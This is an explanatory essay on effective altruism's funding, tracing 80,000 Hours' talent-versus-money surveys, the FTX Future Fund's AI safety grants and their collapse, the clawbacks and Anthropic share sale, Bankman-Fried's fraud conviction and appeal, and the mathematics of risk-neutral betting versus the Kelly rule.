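Commenters on the movement's forum and elsewhere found it odd that these organisations were hiring so slowly if one more employee was worth millions. The organisations had taken on only about 30 to 50 people between them in the past year. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, 80,000 Hours (2018) tried to explain the slow hiring.

80,000 Hours had never had much confidence in these estimates. Its longest discussion of them, *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, appeared in May 2019 and advised people not to rely on them when choosing a career. 80,000 Hours thought the leaders had quite probably made mistakes. Most had spent a couple of minutes on the question, and many had a reason to overrate their own staff. It is also easier to imagine losing a colleague than to imagine all the useful things one could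 do with $3 million. In the 2017 survey, many people answered one of the harder questions with 1/x when they meant x.

The results also look noisy. The median for senior hires tripled between 2017 and 2018, while the average fell from $8.2 million to $7.4 million. Fewer than thirty people answered each time, and some had seen the earlier results before giving their own figures.

Even accurate survey answers could have misled people choosing careers. A leader who can raise money whenever she needs it has little use for another donation, so she would want a huge sum to give up an employee. Her answer mostly shows that her organisation doesn't need more money. A donor could instead give to a poorer organisation, and the survey didn't measure how much good that would do compared with taking a job.

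The question also concerned people who had already been recruited and trained. 80,000 Hours gave the example of an organisation whose hiring process takes a month of senior staff time, which it values at $100,000. Someone who has already been through that process is worth $100,000 more to the organisation than an equally good candidate who has not.

But 80,000 Hours pointed out that some employees are probably worth far more than their closest rivals. Suppose that managing any new employee costs $100,000 a year in a manager's time, and that three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 worth of good. Once that cost is subtracted, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36 percent more than the second-best but adds five times as much. This also explains how an organisation can value its recent hires highly and still turn down the next applicant.

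In the 2017 survey, 80,000 Hours also asked how much more good each organisation could do over the next three years with twice the funding, and how much more with twice as many equally good applicants. The median answers were 28 percent for funding and 40 percent for applicants. Leaders wanted people more than money, but the gap was modest, and these answers alone would not suggest that a senior hire was worth $3 million. Asked how much more good a donor could do with $1 billion than with $100 million, the median leader said 4.5 times, which implies diminishing but still considerable returns to money.

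The surveys are therefore decent evidence that leaders felt short of people, but a poor measure of how much a person was worth. The respondents were also employers, who benefit when more people apply for their jobs.

### Applicants and the shortage of judgement

Many readers understandably took "talent-constrained" to mean that talented people were in demand, but those who applied often found they were not. In 2019, 80,000 Hours estimated that any one application had a less than 10 percent chance of success, sometimes much less, and that the roughly 20 organisations in its survey together advertised only about 20 to 40 posts a year. It warned against planning a career around getting one.

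A job can be both very valuable and very hard to get because hardly anyone can do it well, so the value of pursuing it depends on the chance of getting it. In 2021 Todd said he would typically prefer one more good person in a junior or supporting role to a donor who gave between $400,000 and $4 million a year. At the bottom of that range, a 10 percent chance of such a role is worth $40,000 a year. That is far more than the typical donor gives, but someone who could reliably give $150,000 a year should keep donating unless she has reason to think her chances are much better than average.

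In April 2019, 80,000 Hours conceded that its talk of talent gaps had confused people. It added a note to its original article saying that it was much more useful to name the specific skills each problem needed. In 2018, the leaders most often wanted generalist researchers and people with experience in operations and management. They also thought the movement as a whole needed experts in government and machine learning. Philosophers came last, and the movement already had too many of them.

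Even advice about specific skills can go out of date before anyone has time to follow it, which makes it risky to choose a degree based on it. Effective altruist organisations badly wanted web developers in 2016, but a year later none of the leaders surveyed listed web development among the movement's needs. Operations rose from the middle of the list in 2017 to the top in 2018.

There was also a deeper disagreement about what was scarce. In the 2017 survey by 80,000 Hours, one leader wrote that the difficulty was learning to trust people and training them, and that there might be no shortage of people who could eventually do the work. Open Philanthropy's experience supports this. Even after a long selection process for research jobs in 2018, in most cases it couldn't tell who would be a good fit until about two months into a trial period in the office. When leaders and senior staff answered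 a similar survey in 2019, the other constraint they mentioned most often was a lack of capacity to manage and train newcomers.

On this view, the movement had money and willing people, but too few members who could judge which people and projects were worth funding. More applicants would then have made this shortage worse, because somebody has to read the applications. The simple model leaves this out because it treats every extra worker as immediately useful. If established staff have no time to supervise anyone, a field may gain almost nothing from its next ten recruits and a great deal from one good manager or grantmaker.

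Open Philanthropy's spending also fits this account. It had money available but too few people to decide where to send it, and after 2017 it held its grants roughly level for several years so that it could assess its progress and hire more staff.

### Forty-six billion dollars and 7,400 people

By about 2019 Todd was wondering whether the number of people was catching up with the money, because no new donor on the scale of Good Ventures had appeared. Then technology shares and cryptocurrencies soared. In July 2021 he published new estimates in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* He said most of them were off the top of his head.

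Todd put the money committed to effective altruism at about $46 billion, up from around $10 billion in 2015. Good Ventures accounted for $22.5 billion and the founders of FTX for $16.5 billion, together 85 percent of the total. Todd thought his estimate could easily be off by $10 billion. Ugarte, who reworked some of the figures in *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet*, thought the total was roughly right.

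Todd compared the money donors had committed with the movement's size. It had about 7,400 active members, a number that had grown by perhaps 10 to 20 percent a year between 2018 and 2020. Donors had therefore committed more than $6 million per active member. The movement was spending about $420 million a year, roughly 1 percent of the committed money.

He illustrated the change with figures he called semi-made-up. He assumed that donors employ 30 percent of the movement's members at $100,000 each and can spend 2 percent of their wealth every year without using it up.

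| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed wealth | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| People | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly income from the wealth | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of employing 30 percent of the people | $75 million | $225 million |
| Left over each year | $125 million | $775 million |

Todd called this surplus a funding overhang. He thought it was largest in work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety, and in building the movement. It was less clear that global health had one.

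Donors can still invest the extra $775 million, or spend it on academics and others outside the movement. But AI safety, unlike biosecurity, had no established profession that could take the money, so Todd thought its funds had been slower to reach anyone. That made certain people extremely valuable, and he listed researchers who could think of large projects, entrepreneurs who could run them, and grantmakers who could tell which ones were good. He would usually choose one more such person over another donor giving $3 million a year, and often over one giving $10 million.

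By this reasoning, FTX's success lowered the value of earning to give for nearly everyone else, even though Todd wrote that it was arguably a huge vindication of the approach. He now advised people early in their careers to consider other options very seriously before earning to give, and those already doing it to think about switching, especially if they had no realistic chance of becoming extremely rich.

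### The case for smaller donors

The overhang is an average across projects, and a small donor doesn't have to give to an average one. 80,000 Hours accepted in 2021 that Open Philanthropy often couldn't make small individual grants and didn't cover many promising problems. Todd compared smaller donors to angel investors, who back start-ups before venture capitalists will. A donor who knows a researcher may spot a good grant before any foundation has heard of her. Donors could also invest their money until the overhang shrank, or support global health.

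Another argument for earning to give was that Open Philanthropy generally wouldn't pay more than half of an organisation's budget, at least when it funded groups that built the movement. A group at that limit needed another dollar from other donors for each additional dollar from Open Philanthropy, however much Open Philanthropy had to give. 80,000 Hours warned in 2017 that such groups could run short of money within five years unless they found new donors, though the same article reported that their leaders were more worried about hiring.

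These arguments apply most to donors with good information or unusual priorities. They apply less to someone who would give to a well-known AI safety group that Open Philanthropy already supports, since the foundation might have filled the funding gap anyway.

The estimate of the movement's wealth depended partly on FTX. Todd warned in his 80,000 Hours article that the company's value could easily fall by 80 percent in a market crash, and that its founders couldn't sell much of their stake without driving down the price. Without FTX, his illustration would still have included about $33.5 billion. Two percent of that is $670 million a year, about three times the cost of employing the people, so the movement as a whole would still have been shorter of staff than of money.

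A field that had grown to match one donor's promises would have been in much more trouble. In the last row of the earlier table, 160 people share a budget that once paid for 40, and donating $150,000 does six times as much good as adding another worker.

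## How FTX money reached AI safety and how it was lost

Bankman-Fried became part of effective altruism in 2014. In April 2022 he told The New York Times that he had chosen a lucrative career so that he could give away much more money. The newspaper repeated this after FTX collapsed, in an article that also ran in The Seattle Times. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) reported that he said he had taken a job in finance and moved into cryptocurrency in order to earn to give. Nobody else who earned to give had been nearly as successful.

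### Alameda's first year

Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, hired several of its first employees from the movement. One of the firm's early plans was to profit from the higher price of bitcoin in South Korea and Japan. A trader who could buy bitcoin elsewhere, sell it in those countries and bring the money home would make a nearly certain profit each time.

A former employee described how this went in online comments on the resignation statement of Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, who ran Bankman-Fried's grant programme until November 2022. By this account, every scheme Alameda could think of in South Korea failed because of the country's controls on moving money. In Japan, Alameda set up a local company and made perhaps $10 million to $30 million, then lost nearly all of it through bad trades and mismanagement. Bankman-Fried lost millions on one large bet on ether,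 another cryptocurrency, against the predictions of a colleague who was better at such trades.

Many of the staff left together in 2018. According to the same former employee, senior staff offered to buy Bankman-Fried out, but he was in a strong position because he had registered the firm in his name alone, and he bought them out instead. The former employee had clashed with him, took no part in the negotiations and was writing from memory, so the details are uncertain. If the account is right, Alameda had little to give away after its first year, and the fortune that later reached AI safety came mostly from elsewhere.

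The money came from FTX, which *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* describes as a $32 billion exchange at its height. Another person who had left Alameda remembered Bankman-Fried saying in public that he had bet the whole company on FTX while giving it less than a 20 percent chance of paying off.

### A billion dollars and five staff

Bankman-Fried and several FTX colleagues announced the Future Fund in February 2022. It planned to distribute at least $100 million, and possibly as much as $1 billion, by the end of the year, according to *Future Fund* (2022), a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum. The higher figure was more than twice the whole movement's recent annual spending.

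Five people ran the fund: Nick Beckstead (chief executive of the FTX Foundation), Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill. Effective altruism was already short of people who could judge grants well, and five of them could hardly assess $1 billion in grants in ten months. The fund therefore spent 2022 testing ways to give money away that took less staff time.

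One was an open call, for which the fund published a list of things it wanted to support, advertised heavily on Twitter and gave people three weeks to apply. It received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69, about 4 percent. The staff thought the call had gone somewhat worse than expected, though still reasonably well, and had no plans to repeat it soon. They estimated that an hour spent on their other activities produced more than twice as much value.

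Another was regranting, which let chosen individuals award the fund's money. The Future Fund (2022) argued that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. The fund began with 21 part-time regrantors and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked each proposed grant for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the community, and usually decided within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and paid extra if it later supported the same project directly.

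Todd had valued small donors because they knew researchers personally. Regranting let people with that knowledge give away Bankman-Fried's money, so they no longer had to earn money to donate.

The staff also chose some projects themselves. By June 2022 the three methods together had produced 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million:

| Method | All grants and investments | Total | For AI | Total for AI |
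|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

The amounts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

AI received about 15 percent of the money. The fund gave more to building up effective altruism ($34 million) and to biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million). Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants, so most of the AI projects with FTX money got it because one well-placed person thought the project was a good idea. Of the fund's 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000 each and came to about $2 million in total.

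The fund did not publish a full list of its regrantors, and readers of its June update argued about whether it should. Some thought that publishing the names would flood the regrantors with requests and make every new acquaintance a possible applicant. Others pointed out that secrecy could hide favouritism and would shut out people who didn't know anyone in the movement. The second group had the stronger case because the open call had ended and outsiders no longer had an obvious way to apply.

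The fund kept growing over the summer, and the New York Times reported that it had promised $160 million by the beginning of September. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) attributes the $160 million to the fund's staff and adds more than $50 million from regrantors. If ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, summarised the fund's own figures correctly, the more commonly quoted $160 million excludes regranting, which produced most of the AI grants.

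### Thirty million in grants, five hundred million in shares

The New York Times counted more than $530 million that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues put into over 70 companies, laboratories, think tanks and individuals concerned with the dangers of AI. About $500 million of it bought shares in Anthropic, and only about $30 million went to grants.

Those grants included:

- nearly $6 million for three projects on large language models, the kind of AI that generates text, to limit disinformation and unwanted behaviour
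- $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a discussion site where people have debated AI risk since the 2000s
- $1.5 million for alignment research at Cornell University
- $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make future AI systems act in line with human interests

The fund also paid for prizes at machine learning conferences, including some for teams that could detect dangerous new behaviour in neural networks. At $100,000 per person, $30 million would pay 300 people for a year, which was a lot for such a small field.

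In April 2022, Anthropic, then about a year old, raised $580 million in a funding round led by Bankman-Fried. Its founders had left OpenAI, and some were effective altruists. According to Kahn, the company wanted both to build powerful AI models and to work out how to stop them from running amok.

People who think safety research needs access to the most capable models, which cost tens of millions of dollars to build, can count much of the $500 million as safety spending, while those who think another company competing to build them makes AI more dangerous might count some of it as harm. In return for the money, FTX got Anthropic shares that it could later sell, whereas it got nothing for its $1.25 million grant to the Alignment Research Center.

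When FTX failed, Anthropic had already received its money and continued operating with it, while some grantees were still waiting for money they had been promised.

### The week of the collapse

In early November 2022 the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk reported a possible conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda, which set off the rush of withdrawals. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

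In their statement, Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions" about the business that had funded the grants. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders and apologised to grantees because the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. They could offer little more than an email address and a promise to answer questions in their own time.

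The $160 million is the total the fund had promised by September, including grants it had already paid, though it is sometimes described as the amount that went unpaid. The New York Times reported that by the time of the bankruptcy, some recipients had received all their money and others only part of it.

Suppose a programmer left a job that paid $150,000 because a regrantor had offered her $120,000 for a year of safety research. When FTX collapses in November, she has received $60,000 and spent $50,000 of it on rent and food. She loses the $60,000 still to come, and her old employer may have hired somebody else. Comparisons of two jobs usually leave out this risk of direct work. A trader whose favourite charity loses its main donor can keep trading and give to that charity or another one.

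The programmer also has to worry about a clawback. A bankruptcy estate, which collects what is left of a failed company for the people it owes, can try to recover payments the company made before it failed. If the estate asks for the whole $60,000, she has only $10,000 left to return.

Jason Lilien, a lawyer who specialises in charities, told The New York Times that charities are vulnerable to clawbacks when donors go bankrupt. Companies that took investments are also vulnerable but may be in a somewhat stronger position, probably because an investor gets something of value in exchange. The estate could sell FTX's Anthropic shares, unlike a research paper that FTX had paid for.

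So even recipients who had received all their money weren't sure whether they could spend it. People close to the AI projects also feared that the link with Bankman-Fried would cast doubt on their research. Kahn thought disillusionment with effective altruism might put talented students off AI safety.

### Giving the money back

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) quickly decided to return its $1.25 million FTX grant. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), it said the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside until it could return it responsibly, but reserved the right to change its mind if customers unexpectedly got everything back. In 2024, ARC reported that it had returned the grant to the FTX estate, minus its legal and administrative costs.

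The organisation admitted that this was an easy case. It hadn't spent most of the money, and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Repayment would be much harder for a group that had no other donors and had spent its grant on a project it would never otherwise have started. Its claim to keep the money might be no better, but repaying it could force the group to close, even though its staff had done nothing wrong.

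Effective Ventures had far more to return. Its two charities, one British and one American, housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and other projects. After Bankman-Fried's conviction, it announced in *EV updates* that it had settled with the FTX estate and paid $26,786,503, everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

The British charity had to be careful even about holding its share, because handling money you suspect comes from crime can itself be a crime. It set aside £3.3 million and $300,000 and obtained a defence against money laundering from the National Crime Agency. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry in December 2022. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the trustees had acted diligently and quickly after the collapse. The British charity returned $4,246,503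 in all, so the American one must have paid about $22.5 million.

The Charity Commission was less satisfied with how the charity had operated before the collapse. One trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, so it wasn't always clear which organisation they were acting for. The charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. The Commission found no evidence that either trustee had acted against the charity's interests or that the charity had failed to manage a conflict over FTX's money. Both trustees have since resigned.

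Effective Ventures funded the settlement partly with money that had come from FTX and partly, it seems, with money from other donors who had agreed to this use. Those donors' money went to FTX's creditors when it could have funded something new. Effective Ventures also decided to break itself up and make its projects independent organisations, after finding that keeping so many in one legal structure exposed them all to the same disaster.

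The estate kept looking for money well after the collapse. In October 2023 it asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena ordering the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco to hand over records of FTX's payments and any contracts. That May the center had published a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, signed by hundreds of AI professors and by leaders of major AI companies. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), the estate told the court that FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022. An estate needs such records to decide whether it has a claim, so the request wasn't an accusation. But the sum was more than five times the Alignment Research Center's grant, and the request alone meant legal work for a young nonprofit.

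Other cases did become lawsuits. FTX and Alameda sued Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality in 2024, according to PacerMonitor's docket for *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The trust that now pursues FTX's claims also sued the Goodly Institute, and the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendants Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026) shows that the case was still before a judge more than three years after the bankruptcy. Unless it settled, a nonprofit that received a grant in the spring of 2022 could therefore not treat the matter as closed for years.

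### Why projects without FTX money lost out too

When a large funder disappears, its grantees apply to the remaining funders, and the bar for funding rises. As a result, a project with no connection to FTX can lose its grant.

Here is a small example with invented figures. A field has two funders, one with $60 million a year and the other with $40 million. Applicants ask for $150 million in total, and everyone agrees how much good each project would do per dollar:

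| Good done per dollar | Cost of these projects | Both funders ($100 million) | One funder left ($60 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $30 million | Funded | Funded |
| 3 | $30 million | Funded | Funded |
| 2 | $40 million | Funded | Rejected |
| 1 | $50 million | Rejected | Rejected |

When the smaller funder leaves, the bar rises from 2 to 3 units of good per dollar. The field loses 40 percent of its money but only a quarter of the good it was doing (80 million units out of 320 million), because the projects it drops are the weakest ones it had been funding. Somebody who earns to give now does twice as much good with the same donation, because the best unfunded project does 2 units of good per dollar instead of 1.

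That is the best case, because it assumes the remaining funder can immediately move its money to the strongest projects. Suppose instead that it has already promised its $60 million, and that the other funder's projects were on average as good as its own. The field then loses 40 percent of the good, or 128 million units, along with 40 percent of the money. This is 48 million units more than in the best case, and the extra loss comes from excellent projects that stop because their funder failed. Emergency grants in the first few weeks can save some of these projects, if somebody has time to find out which were the best.

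Open Philanthropy may have replaced the money that the Alignment Research Center received from FTX. It recommended a grant to the center of $1.25 million over two years, exactly the sum that had come from FTX. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* dates the grant to November 2022. Open Philanthropy described it as general support that followed an earlier grant that March, and did not call it a replacement, so the matching amounts may be a coincidence. Either way, that $1.25 million was no longer available for anyone else.

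Some grantees had thought about this while FTX still looked healthy. In the comments on the resignation statement, someone at Lightcone explained why the organization had accepted Bankman-Fried's money even though the commenter believed he had a reputation for dishonesty. One reason was that each dollar from him left Open Philanthropy and other funders with an extra dollar to spend on better things. The commenter also expected FTX's money to give Lightcone more freedom to follow its own plans. But Lightcone went to another funder for a loan to buy property, partly because the commenter worried about a longer entanglement with FTX.

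The first reason is sound if the grantee can keep the money. A grantee who later has to return it will need the other funders after all, at the same time as everyone else.

### How large was the loss?

The Future Fund's grants were large for the field. It earmarked about $30 million for AI in roughly six months, nearly as much as the Long-Term Future Fund has awarded for all purposes since 2017.

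But Bankman-Fried's expected future grants were worth much more to the field than the money it had already received. Kahn reported that the Future Fund had promised to give as much as $1 billion a year, with much of it going to work like AI safety. Todd's 2021 figures suggest a more cautious estimate of $330 million a year, which is 2 percent of the FTX founders' $16.5 billion. AI had received 15 percent of the Future Fund's money by June 2022 and about 19 percent by September, if the New York Times figures are right. At those shares, AI would have received roughly $50 million to $60 million of the $330 million each year.

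That is about a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2024. The estimate is crude, since Bankman-Fried might have given faster or lost interest, and FTX might have lost value even without a fraud. His fortune was also never as large as it looked, because FTX did not have the money it owed its customers. AI safety lost funding it had expected but never really had, which still mattered to people who had planned their careers around what they expected donors to spend.

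The loss was much smaller than "more than $530 million" suggests, because Anthropic kept its $500 million.

### The sale of the Anthropic shares

FTX's Anthropic shares became one of the estate's better assets. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google agreed the next month to invest up to $2 billion. The estate held about 7.8 percent of the company and wanted to sell while interest in AI was high. Some FTX customers objected, but the estate compromised with them and the court approved the sale, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

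In early 2024 the estate agreed to sell two-thirds of the stake, 29.5 million shares, to 24 buyers for $884 million. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* names ATIC Third International Investment, an Abu Dhabi company, as the largest buyer. ATIC paid $500 million, as much as FTX had paid for the whole stake. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, spent about $100 million. Craig Falls, Jane Street's head of quantitative research, spent $20 million of his own, according to Coinspeaker's *FTX Offloads Two-Thirds of Anthropic Stake for $884M amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*.

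The buyers paid about $30 a share. FTX had paid roughly $11, assuming the 29.5 million shares were exactly two-thirds of the stake it bought for $500 million. At $30 a share, the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion. Livewire Markets' *Jailed crypto kingpin SBF invested $500m in AI startup Anthropic* puts the total proceeds at around $1.4 billion. Based on these two figures, the estate made a profit of $800 million to $900 million.

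The proceeds went to the estate to repay FTX's customers and other creditors. Anthropic received none of the money because the buyers bought existing shares from the estate, and no AI safety charity received any either.

Livewire Markets also calculates that the stake would have been worth almost $15 billion when investors later valued Anthropic at $183 billion. That estimate is too high, because Anthropic has issued new shares since 2022 and each old share is now a smaller part of the company. The $15 billion also shouldn't be counted as money that AI safety would have had if FTX had been honest, because Bankman-Fried bought the shares with his customers' money, and an honest exchange might not have been able to afford them.

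## The fraud conviction and the dispute over effective altruism's ideas

The newsletter writer Molly White points out that the Anthropic shares helped a great deal to repay FTX's customers. Bankman-Fried has built much of his defence on that repayment, saying he always had enough assets to cover what he owed. Two courts have held that he would be guilty even if that were true. Effective altruists have argued about how far their ideas led him to commit the fraud.

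### What the courts decided

A federal jury in Manhattan convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on all seven counts, two of wire fraud and five of conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. On 12 June 2026 a three-judge panel of the Second Circuit Court of Appeals unanimously upheld the judgment.

Judge Barrington Parker (2026), in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, called the evidence "conservatively stated, robust". Much of it came from Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written "special privileges" into FTX's code, which gave Alameda a $65 billion line of credit from the exchange. Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, said Bankman-Fried told him to falsify and backdate revenue figures. When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022, Alameda's lenders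 recalled some of their loans, and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, said Bankman-Fried directed her to repay them with FTX customers' money. He also spent customers' money on investments, property and political donations, while assuring the public that their deposits were safe.

Bankman-Fried testified that he had expected Alameda to repay everything. He said its assets exceeded its debts, including the $8 billion it owed FTX, by about $10 billion. Kaplan let him tell the jury this, but excluded evidence of what his investments were later worth. Parker agreed, because intending to repay is no defence. The fraud was complete as soon as the money went to Alameda, however strongly Bankman-Fried believed he might return it.

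Parker relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court case. A painting contractor had won public work by lying about where it would buy its supplies. It did the painting properly, but the Court held that tricking someone into handing over money is fraud whether or not the victim ends up poorer.

Suppose the treasurer of a chess club secretly bets the club's $1,000 on a horse and wins. Even if he returns the $1,000 and keeps only the winnings, he has exposed the members to a risk of loss they never agreed to.

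Bankman-Fried petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September 2026. According to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026), he complains that prosecutors were allowed to suggest customers had lost huge sums, while he was not allowed to show that they had got their money back with interest. He also calls the forfeiture an excessive fine. The government had until 16 November to respond, according to EconoTimes's *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). He does not ask the Court in either complaint to make an intention to repay a defence, so a victory would not change that part of the law.

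He has also asked President Trump for a pardon. *Convicted FTX founder Bankman-Fried asks for Trump pardon* (Ni, 2026) reported his formal application in June. Trump had told The New York Times in January that he did not plan to grant one, and the White House repeated this in February, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried begs Trump for pardon, gets bipartisan ‘No’*. In November 2026 Bankman-Fried was still in a California prison. He told The Economist's podcast that FTX had been a legitimate and successful business, as the Greek news site newmoney reported in *Σαμ Μπάνκμαν Φριντ*.

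### What Ellison said about his ideas

Ellison is the main source on how Bankman-Fried thought about right and wrong. She met him at Jane Street, joined Alameda in March 2018, dated him on and off, and was the firm's sole chief executive when it collapsed. She pleaded guilty and testified for three days under a cooperation agreement.

She told the jury that he called himself a utilitarian and thought the only moral rule that mattered was to do whatever created the greatest good for the greatest number. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like 'don't lie'*, she also said he believed that people's attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" under utilitarianism didn't work.

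Most utilitarians do defend such rules, arguing that people overrate their own reasons for making an exception, that others usually find out, and that nobody can cooperate with people who lie whenever they calculate that lying will do more good. If Ellison is right, Bankman-Fried knew these arguments and rejected them.

She also said this made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal over time", according to Katersky's ABC News report, *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says* (2023). When she joined Alameda, she would not have believed that she would one day send false balance sheets to lenders. Bankman-Fried chose a version of the balance sheet that hid roughly $10 billion borrowed from customers, according to the summary of her evidence in Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts*.

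Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence, which gave her an obvious reason to blame Bankman-Fried. When Judge Kaplan sentenced her to two years, he said he had failed to find "the slightest error of fact, the slightest inconsistency" in her evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Caroline Ellison?*. That strongly supports her testimony about loans and balance sheets, which lawyers could compare with documents, but nobody can check her explanation of her own motives in the same way.

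Ellison also recalled Bankman-Fried saying he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good. Kaplan mentioned the coin flip when he sentenced Bankman-Fried. He said Bankman-Fried knew that what he did was wrong but "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught", as The Spokesman-Review reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*. In Kaplan's view, Bankman-Fried had treated getting caught as one more bad outcome to weigh by its probability.

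### The doubling bet

Bankman-Fried had defended much the same gamble in public. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him on his podcast whether he would play a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49 percent chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried said he would, with some caveats, such as whether the second Earth would double the value of the first. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, until nothing was left. Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with something enormously valuable.

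This is risk-neutral reasoning, which values a gamble at its average outcome, however likely ruin is. A single round multiplies the stake by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 on average, a gain of 2 percent. Here is what happens to somebody who stakes everything each time:

| Rounds | Chance of having anything left | Amount left if so, in multiples of the stake | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
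| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | about 1 million | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the average holding is 1.22 times the stake, but only about one player in 840 has anything left. Each further round raises the average by 2 percent, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop.

Many investors who would like to go on investing use a rule published by the physicist John Kelly in 1956. It gives the stake that makes money grow fastest over a long series of bets. For an even-money bet, the stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, as a share of current wealth:

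*51% − 49% = 2%*

Someone with $1,000 would therefore stake $20. Ten losses in a row, the worst possible result, would leave her with $817. Her average after ten rounds is only about $1,004, so she gives up nearly all of the all-or-nothing player's expected profit to avoid losing everything.

Larger stakes can slowly ruin people even though every bet is in their favour. If a player stakes 10 percent of her money each time, a win followed by a loss leaves her with 99 percent of what she had (1.1 × 0.9). After 1,000 rounds, players who do this have on average 7.4 times their original money, but the typical player has only about 5 percent of hers, because a few extremely lucky players raise the average.

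Bankman-Fried knew the Kelly rule and thought it too cautious for him. In December 2020 he discussed on Twitter a bet on which someone with $100,000 who followed the rule would stake about $10,000, and said he would probably stake about $50,000. The rule suits someone who would gain as much by going from $1 million to $2 million as by going from $2 million to $4 million. Bankman-Fried wrote that each extra dollar was worth nearly as much to him as the one before, because he wanted to give the money away.

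### Why a donor can take more risk, and how much more

This has some merit. A private investor's second million makes much less difference to her life than her first, but a donor's second million may do almost as much good as the first because both are small compared with what everyone else gives to the same cause.

Suppose a cause has $1 billion, and each doubling of its money does the same amount of good. One donor holds $1 million of that money and can bet it all on a 51 percent chance of doubling it. The cause would end up with either $1.001 billion or $999 million, and an extra dollar would do almost the same amount of good in either case, so she should take the bet. If a thousand donors like her make independent bets, the cause will probably end up a little richer, even though nearly half of them lose everything.

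A donor who owns half of the $1 billion should refuse the bet. Winning would raise the total by 50 percent, but losing would halve it, which is as bad as doubling it would be good. She should agree only if she has at least a 63 percent chance of winning. With a 51 percent chance, the bet helps the cause only if the donor supplies less than about 4 percent of its money.

By Todd's 2021 estimates, the founders of FTX held about 36 percent of the money committed to effective altruism. With that share, they would have needed a 59 percent chance of doubling their fortune to justify risking all of it. The 59 percent figure assumes a particular rate at which extra money becomes less useful, and nobody knows that rate precisely. But Bankman-Fried's argument for taking unusual risks became weaker as he became richer, because his fortune made up more of the total.

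The bets also have to be independent, because a hundred donors who all own the same shares face the same risk as one very large donor. Most of the movement's committed money in 2021 came from Facebook shares and cryptocurrency, and a crash in technology markets could hit both at once.

Even a donor who should be risk-neutral has to count the harm a failure does to others. A $100 bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the stake and a 49 percent chance of losing it has an expected gain of $2. If losing also does $5 worth of harm to someone else, the expected harm is $2.45, and the bet is no longer worth taking. FTX's failure left grantees with unpaid grants and legal bills, and customers without access to their money.

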